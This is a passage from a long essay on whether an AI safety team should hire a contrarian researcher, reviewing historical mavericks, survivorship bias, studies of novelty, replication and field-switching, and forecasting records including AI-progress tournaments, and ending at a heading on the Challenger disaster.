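In 1903, René Blondlot, a respected physicist in Nancy, France, announced a new form of radiation, which he called N-rays after the city. The idea was not outlandish, because physicists had discovered X-rays and radioactivity within the previous ten years. Blondlot's evidence was that N-rays made a faint spark or a dimly glowing screen look slightly brighter, which he judged by eye in a dark room.

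Dozens of other physicists also reported seeing N-rays, as Louis and Dubova mention, but several well-known physicists in Britain and Germany could not see them. In 1904, the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory to watch an experiment in which an aluminium prism was supposed to spread the rays out. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, but the experimenters continued to report the same readings. Interest in N-rays outside France collapsed soon after he published what he had done. The episode lasted about 18 months and did little harm beyond lost time and some damaged reputations.

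René Blondlot, who announced the discovery of N-rays in 1903, was hardly a contrarian in Nancy, where his colleagues also reported seeing the rays. Robert Wood disagreed with everyone else in the room when he visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904 and concluded that the rays did not exist.

### What the four cases have in common

| Case | Prevailing view | Dissenter's evidence | Main test | Time | Cost of the error |
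|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall and Warren | Acid causes ulcers | Bacteria in almost all ulcer patients | Treatment trials | About 10 years | Years of avoidable illness |
| Shechtman | Crystals cannot have tenfold symmetry | A pattern of electron spots | Repetition in other laboratories, then X-rays | About 10 years | Delayed research |
| Duesberg | HIV causes AIDS | Objections to other people's data | Drug trials; comparisons of infected and uninfected people | About 8 years | Roughly 330,000 deaths, through government policy |
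| Blondlot | New kinds of ray are plausible, but many physicists outside France could not see these | Small changes in brightness, judged by eye | Secretly removing the prism | About 18 months | Wasted research |

The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is that Marshall, Warren and Shechtman produced new results that their opponents could check, and those results held up. *Questioning the HIV-AIDS Hypothesis* objects that Duesberg and the other prominent denialists had never worked with HIV. Blondlot did offer an experiment, but it depended on the judgement of an observer who knew what they were supposed to see. Neither eminence nor persistence separates the two groups. Duesberg and Blondlot had much stronger reputations than Marshall, who had not yet finished his training, and all of them were stubborn.

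The successful dissenters also needed about ten years to convince their fields, but a safety team may have a few weeks to advise on a release. It would usually have to decide what to do before anyone knew whether its contrarian was right. It can still consider how much harm the contrarian's proposal could do and how easily it could be reversed. Giving antibiotics to volunteers in a trial risked little and was easy to stop, whereas withholding treatment from a country's AIDS patients risked many lives, was hard to stop, and could not be undone for those who died.

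A scientist's record of being right is reassuring, but less so than one might expect. Around 1950, Linus Pauling worked out the coiled structure found in many proteins by dropping an assumption that had misled leading British crystallographers. From 1970, he promoted large doses of vitamin C against colds and later against cancer, but randomised trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit for patients with advanced cancer. He was also wrong to reject Dan Shechtman's discovery of quasicrystals, though there he was defending the conventional view.

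### The mavericks nobody remembers

Marshall and Shechtman were right, and Duesberg and Blondlot were wrong. These four cases do not show how often mavericks are right, because choosing different examples could give a different proportion.

The larger problem is survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions only from the cases that remain visible. Scientists who defy their field may win a Nobel Prize if they are right, but those who are wrong usually publish a few papers that hardly anybody reads.

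The record of famous mavericks can greatly overstate how often dissenters are right. Suppose 1,000 scientists each reject their field's consensus on something important, and only ten are right. Historians remember eight of those ten, along with two of the 990 who were wrong, because those two made spectacular mistakes. In a book with one chapter on each remembered scientist, eight of the ten chapters would be about people who were right, even though only 1% of the original dissenters were.

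Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 were right, and that historians remember the same share of each group as before. The book would have about 82 chapters, 98% of them about people who were right. The true success rate would be ten times higher, but the share of triumphs in the book would rise only from 80% to 98%. A hiring committee could learn almost nothing from the book about which of the two success rates is the real one.

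The record also omits some dissenters who were right. If Shechtman had believed his group leader and put the sample away, nobody would count him as a maverick. Calculating a fair success rate would require a list of dissenting claims recorded before the outcomes were known, including claims their proponents later abandoned. Historians rarely have such a list, although forecasting records come closer.

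### Famous teams

Lists of successful research teams suffer from the same bias. One review picked seven teams that had greatly influenced research or society:

- the RAND Corporation, which shaped American nuclear strategy
- the Santa Fe Institute, which pioneered the study of complex systems
- Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which developed much of personal computing
- Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor
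- Skunk Works, which designed advanced aircraft for Lockheed
- the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, which built the first atomic bombs
- the partnership of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky

The teams seem to have been good places for a contrarian to work. They had very capable researchers and a clear idea of what they wanted to change. Members were largely free to choose their projects, and they seem to have felt able to voice strange or controversial ideas without losing status. Most leaders had done research themselves.

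The reviewer chose the teams because they had been influential, partly by asking others for suggestions, and did not compare them with similar teams that achieved little. Failed laboratories may also have had brilliant staff, an inspiring vision and plenty of freedom. The reviewer acknowledges this problem, and also reports leaving out some candidates because too little had been written about how they worked. The remaining teams are presumably even less typical than successful teams in general.

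The review also drew on a 2009 meta-analysis by Ute Hülseger, Neil Anderson and Jesús Salgado, which has less of this problem because it also covers ordinary teams. It found that innovation had a correlation of 0.49 with having a clear vision and 0.24 with diversity in members' jobs and skills. The second figure is much higher than the 0.042 that Wallrich and colleagues later found for job-related diversity and performance in general, but its 95% interval is wide, from 0.04 to 0.44. On these figures, a contrarian who shares the team's purpose but disputes its methods seems a better recruit than one who disputes the purpose.

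Los Alamos shows another limitation. Work can be influential without being safe, and a team can succeed completely at something other people wish it had never done.

### When a leading scientist dies

Researchers can avoid much of the survivorship problem by studying whole fields, including forgotten papers. They cannot easily tell which authors were contrarians, so they use proxies, such as whether an author was an outsider or whether a paper combined ideas in a new way.

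The physicist Max Planck complained that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. Studies of major scientific revolutions have found little evidence that established scientists accept new ideas more slowly than beginners. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of Planck's claim on everyday biomedical research. It identified 452 scientists, from a list of 12,935 eminent life scientists, who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active.

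They used the words and subject labels of published papers to map 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked, and matched them with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientist had not died. They compared how activity changed in the two groups. Publication trends had been similar before the deaths, which makes it more likely that the deaths caused the later differences.

After an eminent scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison group. People who had never collaborated with the scientist published 8.6% more. Within five years, these extra papers had offset the collaborators' decline.

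The extra papers also tended to be highly cited. Non-collaborators produced about 38% more papers that ranked in the top 1% for citations and about 26% more in the next 4%, but they did not produce more in the bottom half. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no previous work in the subfield.

This is good evidence that talented outsiders sometimes stay out of a field that would benefit from them. But few of them seem to have been rebels. They mostly worked on the subfield's mainstream topics, drawing on newer research and ideas from elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues checked whether the new papers displaced earlier work and found no sign of a radical break.

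The eminent scientists do not seem to have kept outsiders away on purpose. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 had sat on the panels that review NIH grant applications, and another three had edited journals. The influx of outsiders after a scientist's death was larger when the scientist had been especially accomplished, so Azoulay and colleagues suspect that outsiders hadn't wanted to challenge such a prominent figure. Close collaborators may also have continued to discourage newcomers in tightly knit subfields, although these comparisons show only correlations.

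Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, and a five-person company team is certainly different. Still, a highly respected team leader might discourage objections without ever speaking against them. A contrarian hired onto such a team could keep unusual views quiet until the leader left.

### Novel papers as risky bets

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, measured the novelty of research articles published in 2001 across all disciplines by checking whether each one cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. A pair counted for more if the two journals had little in common. Only 11% of the articles contained any new pair. Wang and colleagues called an article highly novel if its score was in the top 1% for its field.

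*A Cautionary Tale in the Quest for Novelty* reports that citation counts were 15% more dispersed for highly novel papers than for papers with no new pairs. Highly novel papers also had 40% higher odds of becoming a "big hit", one of the most cited 1% of papers in the same field and year. A later version of the analysis, which followed citations for 15 years, put these figures at 18% and 57%. The odds of ending up among the least cited 10%, rather than in the middle, were also 15% higher for highly novel papers.

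A 57% increase in odds still leaves a big hit unlikely. If 1% of ordinary papers become big hits, about 1.6% of highly novel papers do. A safety team might still accept those odds in its search for new methods, but it should be prepared for its contrarian's first few projects to lead nowhere.

The value of a contrarian's work may also take years to become clear. Highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be highly cited in their first three years, but more likely from the fourth year on. They tended to appear in less prestigious journals, and their extra citations came mostly from other fields. In the later analysis, their odds of being among the most cited 1% in their own field were no better than average, but their odds of being among the most cited by other fields were 95% higher. A team that judged a contrarian after two years and asked only close colleagues could easily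 dismiss someone whose work was about to prove useful.

However, a paper can be novel in this sense without disagreeing with anyone. One of the highly novel papers showed how valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, acts on a particular enzyme. It cited 42 journals, which make 861 possible pairs, and nine of those pairs were new. The paper connected facts from separate areas of biology, and nobody had to abandon an existing view to accept its result. The novelty study therefore supports hiring people with unusual combinations of knowledge at least as much as it supports hiring contrarians.

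The finding that novelty is risky also depends on how researchers measure novelty. One analysis of more than ten million papers defined it by unusual pairs of keywords. Highly novel papers again had about 50% better odds of becoming big hits, but their citations were less risky than those of other papers. That analysis suggests that most of the risk comes before publication. This would be another form of survivorship bias, because both datasets contain only published papers, so a contrarian's three-year project that produced nothing would appear in neither.

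### The price of changing fields

Outsiders may bring fresh ideas, but they also have a lot to learn. In *The pivot penalty in research*, published in Nature in 2025, Ryan Hill and colleagues analyzed millions of papers, measuring how far scientists had moved from their earlier work by comparing the journals they cited in a new paper with those they had cited before. When scientists stayed closest to their earlier work, 7.4% of their papers ranked among the most cited 5% in the same field and year, compared with 2.2% when they moved furthest away. Patents showed a similar pattern, and the penalty has grown over the past five decades.

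*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that people who switch early also face the penalty, even though they have less expertise to lose. PhD applicants who wanted to change discipline were less likely to get in, although a recommendation from someone who published in the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate. They were also no more likely than other students to produce exceptional work, so the study found no sign that a few brilliant successes make up for the failures.

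This can be consistent with the study of eminent scientists' deaths, in which outsiders produced a surge of influential papers, because that study counted papers in a subfield and did not measure an outsider's chance of success. If a hundred newcomers enter a subfield and three of them write outstanding papers, the subfield gains three outstanding papers even if the other 97 would have done better in their original fields. The outsiders in the study had also chosen a subfield where they saw an opportunity, and many came from other parts of the life sciences, so they may not have moved far.

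The individual's chance of success matters more to a hiring committee, because a five-person team can hire only one newcomer at a time. The retrained marine biologist from the earlier example would probably need extra time and a colleague who knows the field well. A contrarian who has worked in alignment for years and rejects its assumptions would have less to learn. Neither study measured contrarian opinions, so the penalty for changing fields is not evidence of a penalty for disagreeing.

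### Many papers from the same few people

A team also needs to know how much confidence to place in results that everybody accepts. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) examined 51,292 published claims that a drug increases or decreases a gene's activity. They compared these claims with the results of a large set of automated experiments. A claim counted as replicated if the experiments showed a change in the same direction, so a random guess would be right about half the time.

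For their main analysis, they selected 2,493 claims that had support from more than one paper and consistent results in the automated experiments. They measured how centralised the research on each claim was. Research is highly centralised if a few people are authors on most of the papers, and decentralised if many separate teams contributed equally.

The odds of replication for claims from the most centralised communities were 0.36 times the odds for claims from the least centralised (95% interval 0.27 to 0.48). For example, if a claim from a decentralised community has a 75% chance of replicating, its odds are 3 to 1. Multiplying by 0.36 gives odds of about 1.1 to 1 for a claim from a centralised community, or a 52% chance.

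When all the published support for a claim came from a centralised community of researchers, even a well-supported claim was about as likely to replicate as one from a single paper. Pairs of papers that shared an author agreed with each other 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for pairs from separate teams.

*Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (Wu, Li and Evans, 2018) explains why this might happen. Scientists in a centralised community read the same papers, so they expect the same results. They use the same techniques, so they repeat the same errors, and the same people interpret the data. Something similar presumably happened in Nancy, where every new observer learned to look for N-rays in the same way.

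The study was observational, so centralisation may not be the cause. A difficult topic might attract only one or two laboratories and also produce less reliable results. Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much the automated results varied between conditions, but that would not capture every kind of difficulty. The automated experiments also contain errors.

Even so, the result supports the blind-spot argument for recruiting a contrarian. The predictor of replication was independence, however, which a contrarian can lose by joining the team. If the recruit tests the team's claims with the team's software and data, and signs the same reports, there is still only one source of evidence. A contrarian who brings a different method and is free to report a different answer would add much more, and so might a conventional researcher at another organisation.

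### Citations and harm avoided

Most of these studies measure success by citations. This is reasonable for discoveries, since a paper that thousands of people build on has probably contributed something. But scientists also cite papers to refute them, and fashionable topics attract more citations than neglected ones. Citations therefore measure influence better than truth, which is one reason the evidence from replication is so useful.

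Publication records are a much poorer guide to how much harm a researcher prevents. Suppose a safety team's contrarian notices a fault in a test, and the company postpones a release while the team repairs it. If the fault would have led to an accident, the contrarian's work was very valuable, but there may be nothing to publish because the accident never happened. The contrarian's publication record for that year would look worse than that of a colleague who missed the fault and wrote two papers.

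The harm a contrarian causes can also be invisible. Citation counts would not have revealed the effect of South Africa's AIDS policy. To estimate it, Chigwedere and colleagues had to work out what would have happened under a different policy, and they could check their assumptions against Botswana and Namibia, which faced similar epidemics with similar resources. A company that has released an AI system has no such comparison, because no other company has released the same system after following different advice.

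A safety team can run a small comparison of its own by planting known faults in a test system and counting how many each reviewer finds. It can also keep a dated record of every serious objection, including those it overruled, and check later which were right. Neither method would measure how well the team handles dangers nobody has thought of, which is where supporters of recruiting contrarians expect such researchers to be most useful.

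## How well calibrated dissenters are

A dated record of objections shows how often a contrarian was right. To judge calibration, a team also needs a record of how confident the contrarian was in each objection and a way to score that confidence against the outcome.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score. A forecaster gives each event a probability between 0 and 1, and the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average squared difference between the two:

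Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.25.

Suppose a researcher makes ten predictions, says 90% each time, and gets six right. The penalty is (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, for each correct prediction and (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, for each wrong one, which averages 0.33. A colleague who gives the same ten predictions 60% averages 0.24. The whole difference comes from how confident each of them was. Someone who said 50% every time would average 0.25, which is also better than the first researcher.

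When all the predictions have the same stated confidence, the score splits into two parts:

Brier score = (confidence − share right)² + share right × (1 − share right)

The first part, the penalty for bad calibration, is 0.09 for the first researcher and zero for the colleague. The second part is 0.24 for both and depends on how predictable the events were, so a forecaster can get an excellent score by choosing easy questions. Comparing two candidates' scores is fair only if they answered the same questions.

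The Brier score, where lower is better, also applies to a contrarian who pursues long shots. If two researchers do exactly the same research on approaches that work one time in ten, the one who gives each approach a 10% chance of working will average 0.09, and the one who gives each a 90% chance will average 0.73.

Most people are overconfident, often by about 15 percentage points, so a hiring committee should compare contrarians' calibration with that of the people it would otherwise hire.

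### What opponents of the consensus know

*Knowledge Overconfidence is Associated with Anti-Consensus Views on Controversial Scientific Issues* (Light, Fernbach and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known evidence that dissenters are worse calibrated. In five studies, it compared how strongly people opposed a scientific consensus with how much they knew and how much they thought they knew.

The first two studies recruited 3,249 US adults online, according to *Science opponents believe their knowledge ranks among the highest* (Dolan, 2022). Each participant gave an opinion on one of seven issues: climate change, genetically modified food, nuclear power, vaccination, evolution, the Big Bang or homeopathy. They rated their own understanding of the issue from 1 to 7, then answered 34 true-or-false questions about science.

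Counting people as ignorant because they reject the consensus would be circular. Marginal Revolution's *Confidently Wrong* (2025) explains that Light and colleagues avoided this by asking about uncontroversial facts, such as whether all insects have eight legs and whether lasers work by focusing sound waves.

The strongest opponents of the consensus scored lowest on these questions and rated their own understanding highest. In a third study, 1,173 people could bet on whether they would score above average. Stronger opponents tended to earn less, which suggests that their confidence was sincere. Two more studies, with 501 and 695 participants, found a similar pattern for attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and to measures such as masks.

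The pattern did not hold for climate change, and it was weaker on politically polarised issues. One of the consensus statements is also debatable. Slides from a talk by Fernbach (2023) give the statement on nuclear power as "Nuclear power is necessary and should be expanded", which is partly a political judgement that someone who knows a lot of physics could reject.

Opposition itself may not cause overconfidence. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* links confidence to extreme attitudes, whether positive or negative. A committee that worries about overconfidence in an opponent of its methods might therefore worry about it in the methods' strongest supporters too.

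The main limitation for hiring is that all the participants were members of the public. A safety team would not shortlist anyone who got basic science questions wrong, such as whether lasers focus sound. Among people who can all answer such questions, the link between dissent and ignorance could be much weaker, or even reverse if researchers need to know a field well to find its faults. Light and colleagues also measured how well people thought they understood a subject rather than asking for probabilities, so the ratings cannot be converted into Brier scores.

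Their results are still a reason to check what a contrarian candidate knows. In Portland State University's *Overconfidence bolsters anti-scientific views, new PSU study finds*, Nick Light suggests that overconfidence may hinder learning. A newcomer who knows little about alignment can catch up, but may not try if they already feel like an expert.

### Thirty-eight contrarian climate papers

Rasmus Benestad, a Norwegian atmospheric scientist, and six colleagues studied dissenters more like the people a research team might hire. They tried to reproduce the results of 38 published papers that disagreed with mainstream climate science, and made their computer code public.

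According to the abstract of *Learning from mistakes in climate research*, the papers often left out information that did not fit their conclusions. Others used unsuitable statistics, relied on mistaken physics or tested their models too little, so that a result depended on one set-up. Katharine Hayhoe, one of Benestad's co-authors, went further in the World Economic Forum's *The 3% of scientific papers that deny climate change?* (2017), writing that every analysis had an error and that correcting it brought the result into line with the consensus.

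The apparent failure rate of 100% depends on how the team chose the papers. In *Let's learn from mistakes* (2015), Benestad explains that they picked the most visible contrarian papers to learn why those papers reached different answers. The team did not take a random sample, and Benestad says that treating the work as a statistical study would be a severe flaw. They also did not put mainstream papers through the same process, so the results do not show how much more often contrarian papers go wrong. The World Economic Forum's headline, which called the whole dissenting 3% of the literature flawed, claimed more than the study could support.

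Five journals rejected the paper before a sixth accepted it. One reviewer complained that the choice of papers was arbitrary. The economist Richard Tol, who reviewed an early version, commented under Benestad's post that 38 papers were too many to replicate and too few to reveal patterns. Ross McKitrick, who wrote one of the 38, also recommended rejection, and later asked the journal to retract the pages about his work, as *Anti-scientists* (2016) reports.

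Inexperience could explain some of the errors. Most of the contrarian authors had not worked in climate research for long, and Benestad thinks newcomers easily make mistakes because they lack knowledge that specialists rarely write down. That would fit the penalty for changing fields, which also applies to people who agree with their new colleagues.

An error in a paper does not show that its author was badly calibrated, because the author may have privately thought the result was unlikely to be right. Scientific papers rarely state how confident their authors are in the results, which makes forecasting records especially useful.

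### When the experienced forecasters were too cautious

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. They gave probabilities for 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* analyses the 38 questions with known answers.

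Four of these were about AI. Three concerned scores on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

| What happened | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
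|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Treating each row as a yes-or-no forecast gives the experts a Brier score of about 0.58 and the superforecasters about 0.82. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that anyone could get by always answering 50%. These scores are a little unfair, since they cover only the questions on which AI surprised people, but the comparison between the groups is still informative. The superforecasters did worse than the experts, even though they had spent years learning to forecast and might have seemed a sensible check on excitable AI specialists.

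In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed the previous 18 months and found the same order. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, was one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70–90% as fast as it described.

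Todd was also more optimistic than most forecasters but still underestimated AI progress. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who had predicted such progress. He made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

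Other forecasts were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the median forecasts from a survey with the results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The only large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 points too low. So "almost everyone" in Todd's title is a bit strong, at least for forecasts one year ahead.

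These records count against the idea that people with unpopular views are usually the overconfident ones. A person who expected very fast AI progress in 2022 was closer to the truth than most experienced forecasters, many of whom were too confident that progress would be slow.

### One subject and one direction

A person can correctly predict fast AI progress without being well calibrated in general, so that prediction alone is not enough reason for a team to hire them.

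Suppose 100 people know nothing about technology, but half always expect it to move fast and half always expect it to move slowly. If AI then moves fast, the first half will look perceptive on every AI question, though none of them used any evidence. Results on different AI tests are also closely related, because a more capable model tends to score higher on all of them. Four correct predictions about AI tests may therefore be little better evidence of good judgment than one.

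On the tournament's climate questions, both the experts and the superforecasters expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and this time the experts were further off. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

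Anyone who expected every technology to advance quickly would have done well on the AI questions and badly on the climate questions. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and neither group beat a simple extension of the current trend.

Accuracy on short-term questions also did not show whose view of the distant future was right. The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. This is a problem for a safety team, since a contrarian may disagree with the team about that risk.

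Even large crowds can be well calibrated overall but biased on a particular subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The crowd's probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

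Group averages are also a poor guide to one person's views. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, another of the institute's studies, reports low median forecasts for a difficult programming test, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on it by 2030. A committee that rejected all superforecasters as too cautious would also reject these people.

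### How many approved contrarians would be right

A hiring committee would most like to know how likely a contrarian who impresses it is to be right. It can't get that probability from any of this, but it can at least work out what the probability depends on.

Suppose 5% of contrarian claims are right, and a committee approves 80% of the right claims and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it approves 40 of the 50 right ones and 95 of the 950 wrong ones. About 30% of the 135 approved claims are therefore right.

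The figure is much lower than many people would guess for a committee that decides correctly about 90% of the time. Wrong claims are so common that even the small share the committee misjudges outnumbers the right ones. The result changes a lot with the base rate, the share of claims that were right before anyone examined them.

| Base rate | Right claims approved (per 1,000 examined) | Wrong claims approved | Share of approved claims that are right |
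|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |

All of these numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real base rate for alignment research. It can't be estimated from famous mavericks, because the historical record leaves out most mavericks who failed.

The base rate also depends on what the contrarian claims. A reader of Benestad's post observed that contrarian climate papers offer many explanations for warming, including the Sun, undersea volcanoes and the ozone layer. Suppose a consensus has an 80% chance of being right and five incompatible theories compete to replace it. A contrarian who claims only that the consensus is wrong has a 20% chance of being right. But the five theories share that 20%, so each has a 4% chance on average, or less if the truth could be something nobody has proposed.

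The contrarian candidate for the five-person safety team claims both that the team's methods rest on a false assumption and that a particular new agenda would work better. If claims of the first kind were right 20% of the time and claims of the second kind 4%, the committee's approval would raise those probabilities to 67% and 25%. The team could then have good reason to take the objection seriously in its release advice while treating the new agenda as a gamble.

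To raise the share of approved claims that are right, the committee should concentrate on rejecting wrong ones. With a base rate of 5%, approving every right claim would raise the share from 30% to only 34%, whereas halving the number of wrong claims approved would raise it to 46%. Having a second, equally good committee examine the approved claims independently would raise it to 77%. But if the second committee has the same blind spots as the first, it will approve the same wrong claims, and the share will stay at 30%.

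A 30 per cent chance of success is enough for a search in which one success makes up for several failures, but it would be a poor basis for clearing an AI system for release. A team that hires a contrarian on these odds needs someone who can work hard on an idea that will probably fail without insisting to others that it will succeed.

### Working on an idea without believing it

The philosopher Will Fleisher argues that researchers can rationally defend a theory they don't believe. *Rational Endorsement* (2018) describes an imaginary researcher, Ellie, who defends a theory, plans her research around it and even asserts that it is right. She does not believe it, and Fleisher thinks she shouldn't. But a healthy field needs people like her, because somebody has to pursue theories that are not currently the most probable.

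In *How to Endorse Conciliationism*, Fleisher calls Ellie's attitude endorsement and distinguishes it from both full belief and degrees of belief, such as thinking something 30% likely. This kind of commitment suits a researcher's own theory during an inquiry. Because endorsement has its own standards, a researcher can rationally endorse a theory while thinking it less than 50% likely to be true.

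Distinguishing endorsement from belief could remove a conflict between two earlier findings. In Zollman's simulations, stubborn scientists helped because they kept testing an option after early bad luck, but they were stubborn because they held strong opinions. A researcher who endorses an option can keep testing it while thinking it is probably worse, so the group gets the extra data without anyone having to be overconfident.

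It also lets a contrarian respond sensibly to disagreement. If four well-informed colleagues think an agenda will fail, the contrarian can lower their own estimate of its chance of success from 40% to 15% and still spend the next year on it.

A realistic estimate of a project's chance of success matters even when the team only wants to search for ideas. Suppose a project takes three years of one person's work, and success would be worth 20 such years. At a 10% chance of success, its expected value is two years, so the team should not take it on. At 20%, its expected value is four years, which is more than the work it requires. If a contrarian says 90% in either case, the project appears to be worth 18 years, and the team cannot tell whether it is worth doing.

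The abstract of *A Defense of Endorsement* argues that researchers can sincerely endorse a theory they don't believe, because doing so does not deceive anyone. Fleisher's *Endorsement and Assertion* starts from the fact that researchers commonly assert their theories despite good reasons to doubt theories at the cutting edge. This defence works as long as listeners understand that the speaker may not believe the claim. Listeners at a philosophy conference probably do, but a manager who reads "this safety test does not work" in a release report will reasonably assume that the writer believes it.

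Nemeth's experiments suggest a different drawback. Groups gave less thought to a critic when they knew that someone had assigned the criticism, even if the critic agreed with it. Colleagues might similarly discount a contrarian's arguments if they know the contrarian gives the agenda only a 15% chance. The cases differ because nobody assigned the agenda, and no experiment has compared a dissenter who believes a view with one who only endorses it.

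People may also find it difficult to keep the two attitudes apart. Someone who defends an idea every week for three years, and whose reputation depends on it, has many reasons to start believing it. Fleisher's argument is about what would be rational and does not show how many researchers can keep the attitudes separate.

Every few months, each member of a team could write down the chance that their own agenda will succeed and the chance that each colleague's will. If a contrarian's estimate for their own agenda keeps rising without new results, they are probably coming to believe in an agenda they had at first only endorsed.

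For release advice, all five members could privately write down the chance of a serious fault, and the team could report the median along with the full list. In the tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. If four members say 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and the contrarian says 90%, the median is 4% and the mean is about 21%. The median limits the influence of one very overconfident member, but it would also hide the warning if the contrarian were right, so the managers need to see the full list.

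That arrangement allows the team to do unusual research without one person's overconfidence determining its advice. The arrangement depends on members giving honest numbers, so the committee still has to look for candidates who will give them.

### What a recruiter could observe

Scored forecasts are the most direct evidence of calibration, but the committee needs enough of them. If a well-calibrated candidate makes ten unrelated predictions at 90%, the chance that six or fewer come true is only about 1%. Ten predictions can reveal gross overconfidence, but they are much worse at detecting mild overconfidence. A candidate who says 90% but is right only 80% of the time still has about a 38% chance of getting nine or ten right.

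AI has made forecasting records harder to interpret, because a candidate's impressive recent record might be mostly the work of software. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the ten best bots, but the margin was far too small to rule out luck.

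A hiring committee could test candidates' calibration with experiments that the team has finished but not published. It could describe the same 20 experiments to each candidate and ask them, in the room, to estimate the probability of each result. The questions would cover the subject the candidates would work on, and the committee would already know the answers. Some of the results should be ones that surprised the team, because a contrarian has little chance to stand out on results that everybody expected. No study has tested whether this exercise predicts job performance, but unlike a record of election forecasts, it measures calibration in the relevant field.

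The committee could also ask each candidate to rate their knowledge of a topic before testing it. Examples of the levels would help, since people interpret "good understanding" differently. In the instructions in Fernbach's slides, a person at level 7 can explain how a crossbow's trigger, pin and wire work together, while a person at level 1 might know only what one looks like and that it shoots arrows. A contrarian who claims level 7 on the team's current methods should be able to explain the best case for them. The evidence for this check is moderate at best, because it comes from the general public.

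A candidate's past changes of mind can show that they correct their errors, but none of the calibration studies described here tested whether people who change their minds more often are better calibrated. Todd's early forecasts, for example, were too slow because Todd gave too little weight to a recent speed-up in AI progress and misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since then, but this is one person's account. Some people change their minds to follow fashion, and candidates can rehearse a flattering story, so the committee should ask for something written at the time and check which evidence prompted the change.

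Repeating a candidate's main analysis gives strong evidence about that analysis but weaker evidence about their general judgement. The committee should do this for both candidates so that it can compare them. Benestad's team could not make such a comparison because it checked only the contrarians.

Finally, the committee can ask what would change the candidate's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. They worked together to find the questions that would shift their beliefs the most and have answers by 2030. The contrarian candidate and one of the four existing members could spend an hour doing the same for the assumption they disagree about. Each should name a result that would count against their own view and say how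 far their confidence would fall, so that the team has predictions it can check later.

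## Dissent in organisations where mistakes are dangerous

A well-calibrated researcher can notice a danger and speak up in time but still fail to prevent an accident if the warning doesn't reach somebody who can act on it. Accident investigators can document in unusual detail what happened to warnings, because they can question witnesses and read internal memos. Two of the most thorough investigations followed the break-up of NASA's space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, both with their crews aboard.

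### The night before Challenger's launch

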